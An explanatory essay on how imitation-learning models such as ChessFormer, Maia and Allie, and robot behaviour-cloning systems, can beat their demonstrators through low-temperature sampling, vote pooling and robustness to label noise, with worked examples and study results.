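Instead of lowering the temperature, we could draw several actions at a temperature of 1 and take the most common one. Both methods favour the model's most likely action, so we can ask which temperature matches a given number of votes.

Suppose there are two options and the imitator gives the correct one a probability of 60%. The odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1, and sampling at temperature T changes them to 1.5^(1/T) to 1. A majority vote of eleven samples drawn at temperature 1 is right 75.3% of the time, which is odds of about 3.05 to 1. Since 1.5^2.75 is also about 3.05, a single sample at a temperature of 1 ÷ 2.75, or about 0.36, is right about as often as the vote.

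| Samples in the vote | Chance that the majority is right | Temperature with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 0.53 |
| 11 | 75.3% | 0.36 |
| 101 | 97.9% | about 0.1 |

The temperature that matches a given vote size depends on the number of options and on the probability the imitator gives the correct one. When that probability is 90%, a vote of eleven corresponds to a temperature of about 0.27. Each accuracy in the table is the probability that more than half of the samples are correct. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) uses the same probability as a cautious estimate of the vote's accuracy when there are more than two options, because a correct answer can then win with less than half of the votes.

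Sampling at temperature T = 1/K is exactly equivalent to drawing K actions independently and accepting the result only if all K are the same. The probability that all K are option i is pᵢ^K, so option i's share of the accepted results is pᵢ^K divided by the sum of these powers over all options. This is the usual temperature formula with T = 1/K. A temperature of 0.5, for example, is equivalent to asking twice and accepting an answer only when the two agree. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) bases a sampling method on this equivalence.

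A unanimous vote is much stricter than a majority vote, which is why a majority vote of eleven samples matches a temperature of 0.36 and not one eleventh. In the two-option example, eleven samples that all agree would be right 98.9% of the time. With the four moves at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, ten samples all agree only about once in 9,000 tries, but a single draw at a temperature of 0.1 has the same distribution as those unanimous votes.

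Lowering the temperature is therefore a way to vote on a single move with very little computation, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, while counting votes requires only samples.

Since temperature doesn't change which option is most likely, it shouldn't change the result of a large vote. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) found roughly this with language models. Changing the temperature changed individual answers but rarely the winning answer.

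### The mode and the mean

The argument so far applies only to imitators that assign a probability to each option. Many systems that steer cars or control robots instead output a single number, such as a steering angle, and learn by minimising the squared difference between that number and what the demonstrator did. They therefore learn to copy the demonstrators' mean action, which can be very different from the mode.

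Suppose drivers approach an obstacle, and half steer 30 degrees left while half steer 30 degrees right. A model that predicts "left" is right half the time and wrong by 60 degrees the other half, so its average squared error is 1,800. A model that predicts "straight ahead" is wrong by 30 degrees every time, for an average squared error of 900. Training therefore favours driving into the obstacle, which no demonstrator did. If 60% of the drivers go left, the mean is 6 degrees to the left, and the car probably still crashes.

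The mixture of demonstrators is also an average, but of their probabilities rather than their actions. If half of them pass on the left and half on the right, the mixture gives each side 50% and the middle nothing. An imitator that samples from it passes safely on one side or the other. If the split is 60–40 in favor of the left, an imitator that picks the most probable action always passes on the left.

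Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022), in *ABC*, measured how much reward an agent can lose by imitating the mean. Their simulated agent started in one corner of a square and could earn rewards by going to either neighbouring corner, but entering a zone in the centre ended the attempt. Ordinary behaviour cloning earned an average reward of 758 with 1,000 demonstrations of one route and 779 with 1,000 of the other, but 0.22 with the two sets combined. Their alternative method trains the agent to produce actions that a second network can't distinguish from the demonstrators'. This method tends towards a mode, and it earned 758 on the combined data.

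Their other experiment resembles Proposition 3. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, using 200 demonstrations from a skilled controller, and then added 100 runs of random actions. The random actions moved the mean but not the mode. The reward fell from 631 to 10 with behaviour cloning, but only from 622 to 527 with the method that favours a mode. So even with a lot of data, whether random errors do much harm depends on what the imitator computes from the data.

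Some systems combine the two approaches. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, built a controller for a walking robot that first lists the possible passages between nearby obstacles. One network picks the passage that the demonstrator would most likely have taken, and another predicts a movement for that passage. The second network is trained by squared error, so it averages demonstrations, but this is much safer here because those demonstrations mostly went the same way. In simulation the robot reached its goal in more than 95% of tests, including tests on new maps. A simple rule that always headed for the passage closest to the goal succeeded in 79% of tests in familiar conditions and 67% on the new maps, so the controller needed to learn which passage to take as well as list them.

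Averaging may cause trouble less often in practice than the obstacle example suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by squared error with models that learn a whole distribution of actions, using 28 common robot benchmarks. When both used the same network design, the models trained by squared error did almost as well on most tasks and clearly worse only on a few that needed high precision.

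They also took a model that had learned a distribution and replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. Success at pushing a T-shaped block into place fell only from 97% to 95%, and success at hanging up a tool from 80% to 76%. Both should have fallen much further if the samples had been split between left and right. Even when the block could be approached equally well from either side, the model's samples all went to the same side. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) likewise found few situations in standard robot benchmarks where the demonstrators' actions fell into separate groups. On those tasks the mean and the mode are usually close together, so it makes little difference which of them the robot learns. Chess moves can't be averaged, so a chess model has to learn the probability of each move before it can pick the most common one.

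## How a network pools votes across different situations

A model needs examples of many people choosing a move in the same position to learn how often they play each one. Openings provide these examples because thousands of games start the same way. But Zhang and colleagues point out that between about move 15 and the endgame, most positions in their chess data occur only once. In such a position, the model has only one player's move to learn from, so the majority vote is that player's choice, even if it was a blunder. In a new game, the model soon reaches positions that its training data doesn't contain.

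The models outplayed everyone they had learned from. If voting explains this, they must somehow combine choices that different people made in different positions. If they stored each position separately, like a table with one row per position, voting would stop working soon after the opening.

### Treating similar situations alike

A neural network can pool votes across positions because it computes its predictions for all of them from one set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on one position changes those weights, which also changes the predictions for other positions, especially those the network represents similarly.

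Suppose that a pawn attacks White's queen in a thousand games, in a different position each time. White saves the queen in 850 of the games and overlooks the threat in 150. A table of the move played in each position would list only the mistake for those 150. A network that represents all thousand positions as cases of an attacked queen learns that players save the queen about 85% of the time. At a low temperature, it will save the queen in all thousand positions, including the 150 where White did not, and in new positions of the same kind.

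Pooling votes across situations works only if the positions that the network treats as similar require similar moves. Pooling more widely adds votes but makes them less relevant. Suppose there are two options and each person is right 60% of the time. If the same option is right in all the pooled situations, it gets 60% of the votes. If the other option is right in a quarter of them, the first option's share drops to 55%. That halves its margin from 20 points to 10, so the vote needs about four times as many voters to be equally reliable. If each option is right in half of the situations, the vote is evenly split, however many people take part.

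The network also has to avoid memorising individual choices. With enough weights, it could learn both the general rule of saving an attacked queen and 150 exceptions to it. That would lower its penalty in training but make it repeat the blunders. Zhang and colleagues' chess models had little capacity to do this, since each had about 50 million weights and trained on about 12.5 billion characters of game text.

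Zhang and colleagues mapped their model's internal representations, placing similar representations close together, as evidence that the model represents similar positions alike. Positions that one side had clearly won lay apart from openings, although nobody had given the model an evaluation of any position. This is fairly weak evidence for voting, because the map suggests that the model represents who is winning, but not that it combines players' choices from similar positions. Longer games also tended to be more one-sided, so some of the grouping may reflect the length of the game.

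### When everyone answers the same questions

Pooling votes across situations was unnecessary in the GPT-2 experiment by Abreu and colleagues described in the previous section, because all the simulated demonstrators had beliefs about the same fictional facts.

The facts came from a knowledge graph, which is a set of entities linked by relations such as "place of death". The researchers took the structure of a real graph and had a language model invent new names for its entities. The resulting graph had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. To give a demonstrator a false belief, they replaced one entity in a fact with another of the same type, so a false place of death was still a place. Each training paragraph stated everything that one demonstrator believed about one entity, in stock sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss."

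Ten million paragraphs is about 400 per entity. With 100 demonstrators, each one wrote about each entity roughly four times and repeated the same beliefs every time. The model therefore had plenty of text about each fact but at most 100 independent opinions on it.

A plurality vote becomes much more accurate as the number of demonstrators grows. Suppose each demonstrator has 20% of the facts right, no two share a false belief, and ties are broken at random. The vote is then right 23% of the time with three demonstrators, 65% with ten, 93% with twenty, and almost always with 100. The model's accuracy of over 80% with 100 such demonstrators therefore fits the voting explanation, perhaps with some accuracy lost in training.

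The experiment repeats each question in the same words, though, so it shows only that a network can count votes on one question, not that it can pool votes from different questions.

### When no question comes up twice

Zhang and colleagues tested pooling more directly with a small artificial problem. Each example was a list of 100 random numbers that belonged to one of ten classes. Each class had its own fixed set of 100 weights, one for each number in the list. A class's total was the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights, and the correct class was the one with the highest total.

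Five simulated labellers used the same rule, but with random noise added to every weight. The researchers created 10,000 examples, had a randomly chosen labeller classify each one, and trained a model of the same form on the labels. Each example had only one label, so it was impossible to take a majority vote on any single example.

The model still beat the best labeller when the noise was large and the temperature was low. When there was little noise, the labellers were nearly always right, so the model had little room to improve on them. A lot of noise made them disagree often, leaving more errors that a low temperature could remove.

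The model pools the labellers' votes in its weights. It has only 1,000 weights to fit 10,000 labels, so it can't reproduce every labeller's errors and ends up near the average of the five labellers' rules. Averaging five independent errors shrinks their typical size to about 45% of the original. In a simpler version with two classes, and noise as large as the true weights, a single labeller is right about 75% of the time, compared with about 87% for a model that uses the average of five labellers' weights.

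This was a favourable test because the correct rule, the labellers and the model all had the same form, which guaranteed that the model had a useful notion of similarity. A chess model has to learn such a notion from the games.

### Learning from mostly wrong labels

Researchers in image recognition had already found that networks can learn from very unreliable labels. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on 50,000 images from a standard collection of handwritten digits, after changing 80% of the labels to a random wrong digit. The network misread 8.23% of new digits, compared with 2.29% when half of the labels were wrong and 1.01% when all of them were right.

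The labels were changed only once, before training, so each image always had the same label. If that label was wrong, the network could learn the right answer only from other images. About 20% of the images of sevens were labelled "seven", and about 9% had each of the other nine labels, so "seven" won the vote clearly as long as the network recognised that the images belonged together.

However, Guan and colleagues estimated that 60,000 of these noisy labels carried only as much information as about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, the network did about as well with 1,000 correct labels as with the 60,000 noisy ones.

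In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to identify digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About 11 labels in 101 were therefore correct, compared with about 10 if all had been random. Their best network still identified 91% of new digits correctly.

If the labels on each image had been counted separately, the correct digit would have received about 11 votes on average and each of the other nine about 10, so the correct digit would have come first only about 16% of the time. The network did far better because it combined labels from many images of the same digit. To check that repeated images did not explain this, the researchers also drew the randomly labelled examples from other images and got essentially the same results.

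The vote takes place during training. Each label pushes the network's weights towards predicting that label, and each update applies the average push from a batch of examples. The pushes from random labels largely cancel out, while those from the small surplus of correct labels add up. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made training more robust to label noise. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, adding noise no longer reduced accuracy.

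The type of network made a large difference. With the same 100 random labels for each correct one, a perceptron, which gives each pixel a weight for each digit, reached only 40%. The network that reached 91% was a convolutional network. It applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can treat a stroke like the same stroke shifted slightly to the left, which is presumably a more useful notion of similarity for handwriting.

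The amount of data the network needed also fits the rule that halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. With ten random labels for each correct one, the correct digit's margin over every other digit is about 9.1 percentage points, and the network needed about 22,000 labels, 2,000 of them correct, to reach 90% accuracy. With fifty random labels for each correct one, the margin is about 2.0 points, and the network needed about 510,000 labels. The margin shrank by a factor of 4.6, so the rule predicts that the network would need about 21.5 times as many labels, and it needed about 23 times as many.

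In another test, Rolnick and colleagues mislabeled images with some wrong digits more often than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one, as we would expect from a plurality vote.

### Predicting the missing votes

A computer chose the wrong labels in those experiments, but Guan and colleagues' main study used the judgements of real doctors. The doctors graded photographs of the eye on a five-level scale for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image a second time gave it the same grade only 70.7% of the time. Some of the errors therefore varied between doctors and some between occasions.

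The training set had 126,522 images, but each doctor had graded only some of them. The usual approach is to train a network on the average grade for each image. Guan and colleagues instead gave their network a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded the most images, and one more for all the rest. Each output learned to predict one doctor's grades from the images that doctor had graded. For a new image, the network could then predict every doctor's grade and average the predictions.

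The researchers compared the networks' answers with grades that three retina specialists had agreed on. The usual approach was wrong on 23.83% of images, and averaging the grades predicted for each doctor reduced this to 21.86%. When the network also learned how much weight to give each doctor, the error fell to 20.58%. The study compared networks with one another rather than with the doctors, so it isn't evidence that a model beat its best demonstrator. But it does show that knowing who gave which answer can improve the vote. Zhang and colleagues' chess models couldn't use this method because their training data didn't identify the players.

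### Memorised noise

The digit experiments had thousands of examples of each digit. Robots often have to learn from much less data, so errors in it can seriously hurt their performance. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object and lift it to a target. They started with 10,000 recorded steps by a skilled controller, then added random noise to 20% of the actions and 20% of the recorded situations. An arm trained on these records by behaviour cloning succeeded 44% of the time.

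They then tried to repair the records before training. Their method flags situations and actions that look out of place among similar ones, then uses a model trained on the remaining data to estimate what they should have been. Ordinary behaviour cloning on the repaired records succeeded 91% of the time. So the noisy records still contained most of the information the arm needed, but plain imitation did not extract it. Chen and colleagues blame overfitting, in which the network learns the errors in individual records as if they were part of the task.

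Training five networks on the noisy records and combining their outputs raised the success rate only to 51%. The five networks resembled the Go teams made of copies of one program. They may have differed in some of their errors, but they had all learned from the same faulty records.

Noise that always pushes in the same direction is worse still, because it doesn't cancel out however many examples the network combines. When Chen and colleagues shifted every corrupted value by the same amount, on top of the random noise, the success rate of behaviour cloning fell to 9%.

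In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) try to prevent memorisation without identifying the bad records. During training, their method can treat any action within a set distance of the recorded one as what the person meant to do. It favours whichever nearby actions minimise the policy's uncertainty. Since a network tends to give similar outputs in similar situations, the resulting policy is usually simpler than the raw demonstrations.

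In a test of the method, 20 people each used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey for two minutes. They sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. A robot trained with the method hit the puck significantly more often than one trained by ordinary behaviour cloning. In simulated tasks, the method scored 10% higher on average at crossing an intersection and 39% higher at balancing a pole.

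But the permitted distance has to suit the demonstrators. When Sagheb and Losey made it too large, the policy blurred real differences between situations and could perform worse than ordinary behaviour cloning. Smoothing, like pooling votes, removes errors only if the right action is similar in neighbouring situations.

### Drifting into unfamiliar situations

An imitator can also fail by reaching situations that no demonstrator was in. A self-driving car that learned only from good drivers may have no training data from the edge of the road. If a small steering error takes it there, its next prediction is less reliable, which can take it further off course.

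The effect of these errors grows faster than the length of the run. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, and each mistake takes it off course for the rest of the run. On average, it spends about five steps off course in a run of 100 steps and about twenty in a run of 200. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of steps off course because there are twice as many chances to make a mistake and each mistake affects twice as many steps on average.

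Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, describe this as a common problem with behaviour cloning. They expected a cloned policy to roughly match the demonstrator's average, or slightly exceed it at best, if the demonstrator's mistakes were close to random. Their demonstrators were partly trained AI agents in two simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The cloned policy scored below the average demonstration in six of the nine tasks and above the best demonstration in only one.

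Drift probably explains only part of this. The policies also had few votes to pool, because the researchers used one recorded run for each robot task and ten for each game, all from a single demonstrator. Still, the results show that imitating an imperfect demonstrator doesn't reliably lead to an improvement.

Voting makes drift less likely because it reduces mistakes at each step, but it helps much less once the imitator is in an unfamiliar situation. One remedy is to collect demonstrations in those situations. Brown and colleagues describe a method called DART, which adds disturbances while a demonstrator performs the task, so that the demonstrations cover more situations.

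Weak chess players create such disturbances when they blunder and play on, which they do often, so their games contain many bad positions and attempts to recover from them. A model trained on those games should be less likely to drift into unfamiliar positions than one trained only on near-perfect play. It may still do so against a strong chess program, which can reach positions that rarely come up between weak players.

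## Chess models trained on weak and strong players

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers created the mistakes themselves, so they knew how much the mistakes varied. We can't tell in advance whether a majority vote would remove the mistakes of real chess players. But Lichess rates every player and publishes their games, so researchers can train a network on players of a chosen strength and measure how well it plays.

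### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. Besides the two networks already described, with rating caps of 1000 and 1300, they trained a third on games between players rated up to 1500. They named the networks ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500. The caps set no minimum rating, so ChessFormer 1500 also learned from much weaker players.

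The networks read and write each game one character at a time, as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They are not given the board, so to play legal moves, they must work out from the text where the pieces are. Each training game ends with the result, which comes too late to help the networks predict the moves.

To rate the networks, the researchers needed opponents with known Lichess ratings. They used three weakened levels of Stockfish, a chess program that is far stronger than any human at full strength. Stockfish first played several hundred games against the Maia bots on Lichess, and from these the researchers estimated ratings of about 1552 for level 1, 1842 for level 3 and 2142 for level 5. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and the researchers calculated its rating from those 300 games.

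The researchers varied the temperature from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although elsewhere in the paper the researchers put ChessFormer 1000 at about 1450. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap.

A player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them, so ChessFormer 1000 would beat even its best demonstrators in almost every game. It reached this strength only at low temperatures. Changing the temperature doesn't change the network's weights, so the improvement must come from how the network turns its predictions into moves.

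### Where the improvement comes from

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a low temperature helps slightly on every move or a great deal on a few. They analyzed 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played against Stockfish's level 1 at a temperature of 0.001, which contained about 3,820 decisions. For each decision, they drew 100 alternative moves from the same network at a higher temperature and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. They also checked how often the network chose the moves that Stockfish ranked highest.

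| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Plays the best move | Plays one of the best three | Plays one of the best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of this gain came from a small number of positions, and in some of them the chance rose by more than five points. In one example, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and all but one of Black's options lose a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the network chooses the one good move more and more often.

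Scattered blunders would produce this pattern. If 15% of players overlook a threat and their mistake lowers the chance of winning by 40 percentage points, the network loses six points on average when it samples and none when it plays the most likely move. In a quiet position with several decent moves, the choice hardly matters, so a low temperature makes little difference.

An average gain of 2.15 percentage points per move in the chance of winning can lift a player by hundreds of rating points because the network makes about 38 moves in a game. The gains don't simply add up, since 38 times 2.15 is about 82 points, which would take the network's chance of winning above 100%. Avoiding one blunder is worth less if the network later loses through another.

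The measurement shows that low temperature removes bad moves, but it is limited as evidence for voting because it doesn't show where those moves came from. Some of the removed moves were presumably the players' blunders, which the network had learned to predict. Others may have been the network's own errors, because an imperfectly trained network gives some probability to moves that hardly any player would choose.

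Even at the lowest temperature, the network chose a different move from Stockfish's top choice about 70% of the time. Many of those moves were probably fine, but the network would still be expected to win less than half its games against an opponent rated about 1550.

### Why the third network did not pass its cap

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed to outperform the players it imitated because their moves were less varied. In the researchers' view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random slips, and voting removes those slips. A player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 with extra slips in the same way, so voting helps less.

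They tested this by measuring entropy, which is higher when players spread their choices over more moves. If a share pᵢ of the players choose move i in a position with n legal moves, the normalised entropy is

−[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ] ÷ log n.

The entropy is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players choose all the legal moves equally often. The researchers sampled a million games from each training set and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left about 3,000 positions per set. As they had predicted, the average entropy fell when the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300, and fell again at 1500.

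This result is weaker support than it looks, because entropy measures how varied the moves are, not whether the most common one is good. Suppose two groups of players face a position with 32 legal moves. In the first group, half find the best move and the rest split evenly among five mistakes, which gives an entropy of 0.43. In the second, 40% choose the same mistake, 30% find the best move and the rest split evenly among three other mistakes, which gives 0.41. The entropies are nearly equal, but taking the most common move raises the success rate from 50% to 100% in the first group and lowers it from 30% to zero in the second.

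The entropy measurements were also limited to common positions, which come from the opening, the start of the middlegame and the endgame. This leaves out most of the middlegame, where many of the serious blunders probably happen.

The Maia models provide a more direct test of whether weaker players are stronger players with added slips. If players rated 1100 were like players rated 1900 but with more slips, both groups would usually favour the same move, and a model trained on either group would predict the 1100-rated players' moves about equally well. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) says the developers thought this might be the case and were surprised when it wasn't. The model trained on players rated 1100 predicted just over 50% of the moves of 1100-rated players, while the model trained on players rated 1900 predicted 46% of them.

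McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the two models still choose the same move in 65% of positions. The model for 1500 agrees with the model for 1100 in 74% of positions, and with the model for 1900 equally often. This suggests that a player rated 1100 resembles a noisy 1500 about as much as a player rated 1500 resembles a noisy 1900. That is evidence against a sharp change at around 1500, which the explanation for ChessFormer 1500 depends on.

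### A similar network without the cap

Perhaps ChessFormer 1500 stopped at its cap because a network of this size that processes games as text and doesn't search ahead can't play any better. That would explain all three results, since voting would have raised the first two networks to this limit and the third would have had no room to improve.

Matches from October 2026 make a hard ceiling at that level unlikely. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) introduced a chess network that follows written instructions about playing style and compared it with many other public networks, including ChessFormer 1500 and Chess-GPT, an earlier network by Adam Karvonen. Like ChessFormer, Chess-GPT has about 50 million weights and reads games one character at a time, and Zhang and colleagues built ChessFormer on Karvonen's code. But Chess-GPT's training games had no rating cap.

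Each network played 1,000 games against Stockfish, which was limited to a rating of 2000 on its own scale, and the network always chose its most likely legal move. ChessFormer 1500 earned a rating of 1733 and Chess-GPT earned 1873. Badanin also calculated ratings from all 64,746 games in the study, which put ChessFormer 1500 at 1642 and Chess-GPT at 1786. The two networks never played each other, but Chess-GPT leads by about 140 points in both calculations, so it would be expected to score roughly 70% in a match between them.

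So a network of nearly the same design can play better than ChessFormer 1500. The most likely reason for the gap is the games ChessFormer 1500 learned from, but the two networks may also differ in how long they trained. The file Badanin tested is labeled as saved after 1,030,000 training steps, while Zhang and colleagues list 100,000, so it may not be the exact network from their experiment. If the label is right, too little training is unlikely to explain the weaker play.

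Stockfish's scale is different from the Lichess scale, so the figure of 1733 doesn't mean that ChessFormer 1500 passed its cap. Only the comparison between the two networks is informative here.

The matches rule out a fixed ceiling at ChessFormer 1500's level, but they don't show that less varied moves caused its failure. The network might also copy strong players less accurately than weak ones. As the cap rises, it would then lose more from poor imitation and gain less from voting. Maia and Allie, which cover a much wider range of players, provide some evidence of less accurate copying of strong players.

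### Maia from 1100 to 1900

Each Maia bot in effect plays the move that would win a vote among players of one strength, and Anderson and colleagues reported that all of the bots play above their training level. Lichess ratings from around mid-2024 strongly support this claim for the weakest bot but cast doubt on it for the strongest. The bot trained on players rated 1100 had a rating of 1432 in blitz, where each player has about three to eight minutes for the whole game. The bot trained on players rated 1900 had a blitz rating of 1591, only 159 points higher despite the 800-point gap between the two groups of players.

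In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess user jk_182 found an even smaller difference between three of the models on 20,552 tactical puzzles, in which one sequence of moves wins material or the game. The models trained on players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 performed at ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435 when judged by whether they found the first move, and at 1336, 1362 and 1363 when judged by complete solutions.

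Puzzle ratings aren't comparable with game ratings, but the models can be compared fairly because they all solved the same puzzles. Players rated 1900 are much better at tactics than players rated 1100, but the model that imitated the stronger players seems to have gained very little of that advantage.

### Allie with and without randomness

The Maia results can't separate the gain from voting from the loss through poor imitation, since the bots always take the most likely move. For that we need one network that plays both with and without randomness. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built such a network, called Allie. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the ChessFormer study.)

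Allie has 355 million weights and learned from 91 million blitz games that people played on Lichess in 2022. The researchers sampled the games so that every playing strength was about equally common, and put both players' ratings at the start of each game's record, so a user can ask Allie for moves typical of any rating. The network represents a rating as a blend of two learned signals, one for 500 and one for 3000. A request for 2500 uses one fifth of the 500 signal and four fifths of the 3000 signal.

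The researchers let Allie and the Maia models play on Lichess and collected 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. One version of Allie imitated players with the opponent's rating and sampled its moves at temperature 1. Another always imitated players rated 2500 and used greedy decoding. The researchers matched each opponent with the Maia model trained on players closest to the opponent's rating.

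They then calculated each system's performance rating, the rating that would best explain its score. A system that scores 50% against a group of players performs at their average rating, and one that scores 75% performs 193 points above it.

| System | How it chooses a move | Performance against players rated 1100 | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, imitating the opponent's level | Samples at temperature 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
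| Maia, closest model | Takes the most likely move | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, imitating players rated 2500 | Takes the most likely move | 1799 | 2260 |

Against players rated 1100, Allie sampled its moves and played almost exactly at their level. This matches the theory that a good imitator at a temperature of 1 should play at its demonstrators' average, and it suggests that the network adds few errors of its own at this level. Maia took the most likely move and performed about 150 points above its opponents. This is consistent with a gain from voting, although Maia also differs from Allie in its network and training data.

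With the same sampling method, Allie fell 364 points short of players rated 2500, and it scored 11.1% against players rated above 2400. A perfect imitator would have scored about 50%, so Allie must have failed to reproduce some of what these players do. Less variety in strong players' moves can't explain the gap, because variety affects how much an imitator gains from a vote, and sampling at a temperature of 1 involves no vote.

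Greedy decoding raised Allie's performance against these players by 124 points. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because both versions were imitating players rated about 2500. The gain closed about a third of the gap, leaving Allie 240 points below its opponents. It is probably real, but its size is uncertain because each system would have played fewer than 200 games per rating band if the games were evenly spread.

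The performance rating of 1799 against weak players isn't evidence of a similar gain, because that version of Allie was imitating people rated 2500 and would be expected to beat people rated 1100. It also won almost every game, and a performance rating is very imprecise when the score is close to 100%.

The study also casts doubt on the low Lichess rating of the strongest Maia. Maia was roughly evenly matched with players rated below 2100, which would be surprising if the model trained on players rated 1900 really played at 1591. The rating may be too low because a bot that always makes the same move in the same position can be beaten repeatedly by anyone who replays a winning game. The puzzle results don't have this problem, so they are better evidence than the bots' ratings that the Maia models are close in tactical skill.

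### Copying players who calculate ahead

Strong players work out how the game might continue before choosing a move. The game record contains their moves but not the calculation behind them. Maia, ChessFormer and Allie without added search don't look ahead in this way. They have to predict a player's move from the position or from the moves so far.

Suppose a hundred positions look very similar, and in each of them a player could give up a bishop to attack the king. The attack succeeds in 40 of the positions and fails in the other 60, depending on a detail that shows up only a few moves later. Strong players calculate far enough to give up the bishop in only those 40. Weak players can't see that far, so they give it up at random 40% of the time, which makes them right in 52 positions on average.

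A network that can't tell the positions apart will learn from either group that players give up the bishop 40% of the time. If it samples its moves, it is right in 52 positions on average. If it always takes the most likely move, it keeps the bishop every time and is right in 60. That is better than the weak players and far worse than the strong ones, although the network plays the same way whichever group it was trained on.

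The strong players in this example agree on the move in every position. The network's predictions are split between moves only because it treats positions that need different moves as the same. Although voting can correct disagreement between people, it can't make the network distinguish these positions.

This explanation matches the main results quite well. A network that imitates weaker players plays better than they do, but one that imitates strong players plays worse than they do, even with greedy decoding. The same explanation would also account for the Maia models solving puzzles about equally well, since almost every position in a puzzle requires calculation. Adding search to Allie improved its predictions of human moves only for players rated about 2300 and above, which also suggests that strong players' moves depend on calculation.

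Badanin's experiments support the same conclusion. His main network, trained on about a billion games between players rated at least 1800, reached a rating of 1837 against the limited Stockfish. Further training on games with at least one player rated 2200 or higher raised this to 1890. A version then trained on 17,561 of Magnus Carlsen's games reached 1903, which is not a clear improvement given the margin of error of about 19 points. Carlsen's official rating is 2823, and although the scales differ, the network plainly did not acquire most of his strength.

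Carlsen's games may also have failed to improve the model because there were too few of them. Badanin thinks fine-tuning on a single player would need far more games than exist online. Allie's developers also found their network was short of data. Halving its training games reduced its accuracy at predicting moves by 1.0%, while doubling the network's size improved accuracy by only 0.3%. More games between strong players might therefore close some of the gap.

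Better networks can also close some of this gap. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues used to set the record for predicting human moves, was rated 2271 in Badanin's tests when asked to play like someone rated 2800. That is far above the older imitators but still well below 2800, as far as the rating scales can be compared.

Strong play doesn't strictly require looking ahead, either. Badanin also tested three networks from Google DeepMind that choose their moves without any search, and they rated between 2403 and 2584. The smallest has only 9 million weights, less than a fifth as many as ChessFormer. But these networks learned from Stockfish's evaluations of the available moves, which are the product of a great deal of calculation. A network trained on human games gets only the move played in each position, with no information about why the player rejected the others.

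### Ratings, clocks and illegal moves

A Lichess rating measures how a player does against others in the same format, so it depends on the pool of players. The bot trained on players rated 1100 was itself rated 1432 in blitz, 1513 in the slower rapid format and 1582 in classical, the slowest, a spread of 150 points for the same network. Zhang and colleagues' billion games seem to include every format, so a cap of 1000 doesn't refer to a single level of skill.

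ChessFormer's rating depends on a chain of comparisons. The Maia bots got their ratings from games against people, Stockfish got its rating from games against the bots, and ChessFormer got its rating from games against Stockfish. If the strongest Maia's rating is too low, Stockfish's and ChessFormer's may be too low as well.

Results against a weakened Stockfish can also fail to predict results against other opponents. Badanin found that Otter, another network that imitates people, rated 2021 against Stockfish, while one of Badanin's own networks rated only 1890. Yet Badanin's network scored 56.1% against Otter. To be sure that ChessFormer outplays its demonstrators, we would want to see it play people with the same ratings as those demonstrators.

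Random variation is a smaller problem. A player rated about 1475 should score roughly 11% against Stockfish's level 3 and 2% against level 5, so most of the information about ChessFormer's strength comes from its 100 games against level 1. Badanin estimates the margin of error for 100 games at about 70 points. ChessFormer 1000's lead of about 450 points over its cap is far larger than that, and ChessFormer 1300's lead of about 200 is also fairly unlikely to be due to chance. But this error makes it hard to tell whether ChessFormer 1500 narrowly missed its cap or fell well short.

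Time pressure gives the networks another advantage. People in fast games often blunder because they have only seconds left, which lowers their ratings, but a network doesn't play worse when its clock runs down. Voting should remove many of these blunders, since they vary from one game to the next. However, the blunders are poor evidence of how well the demonstrators understand chess, and with more time the same people might play much closer to ChessFormer's level.

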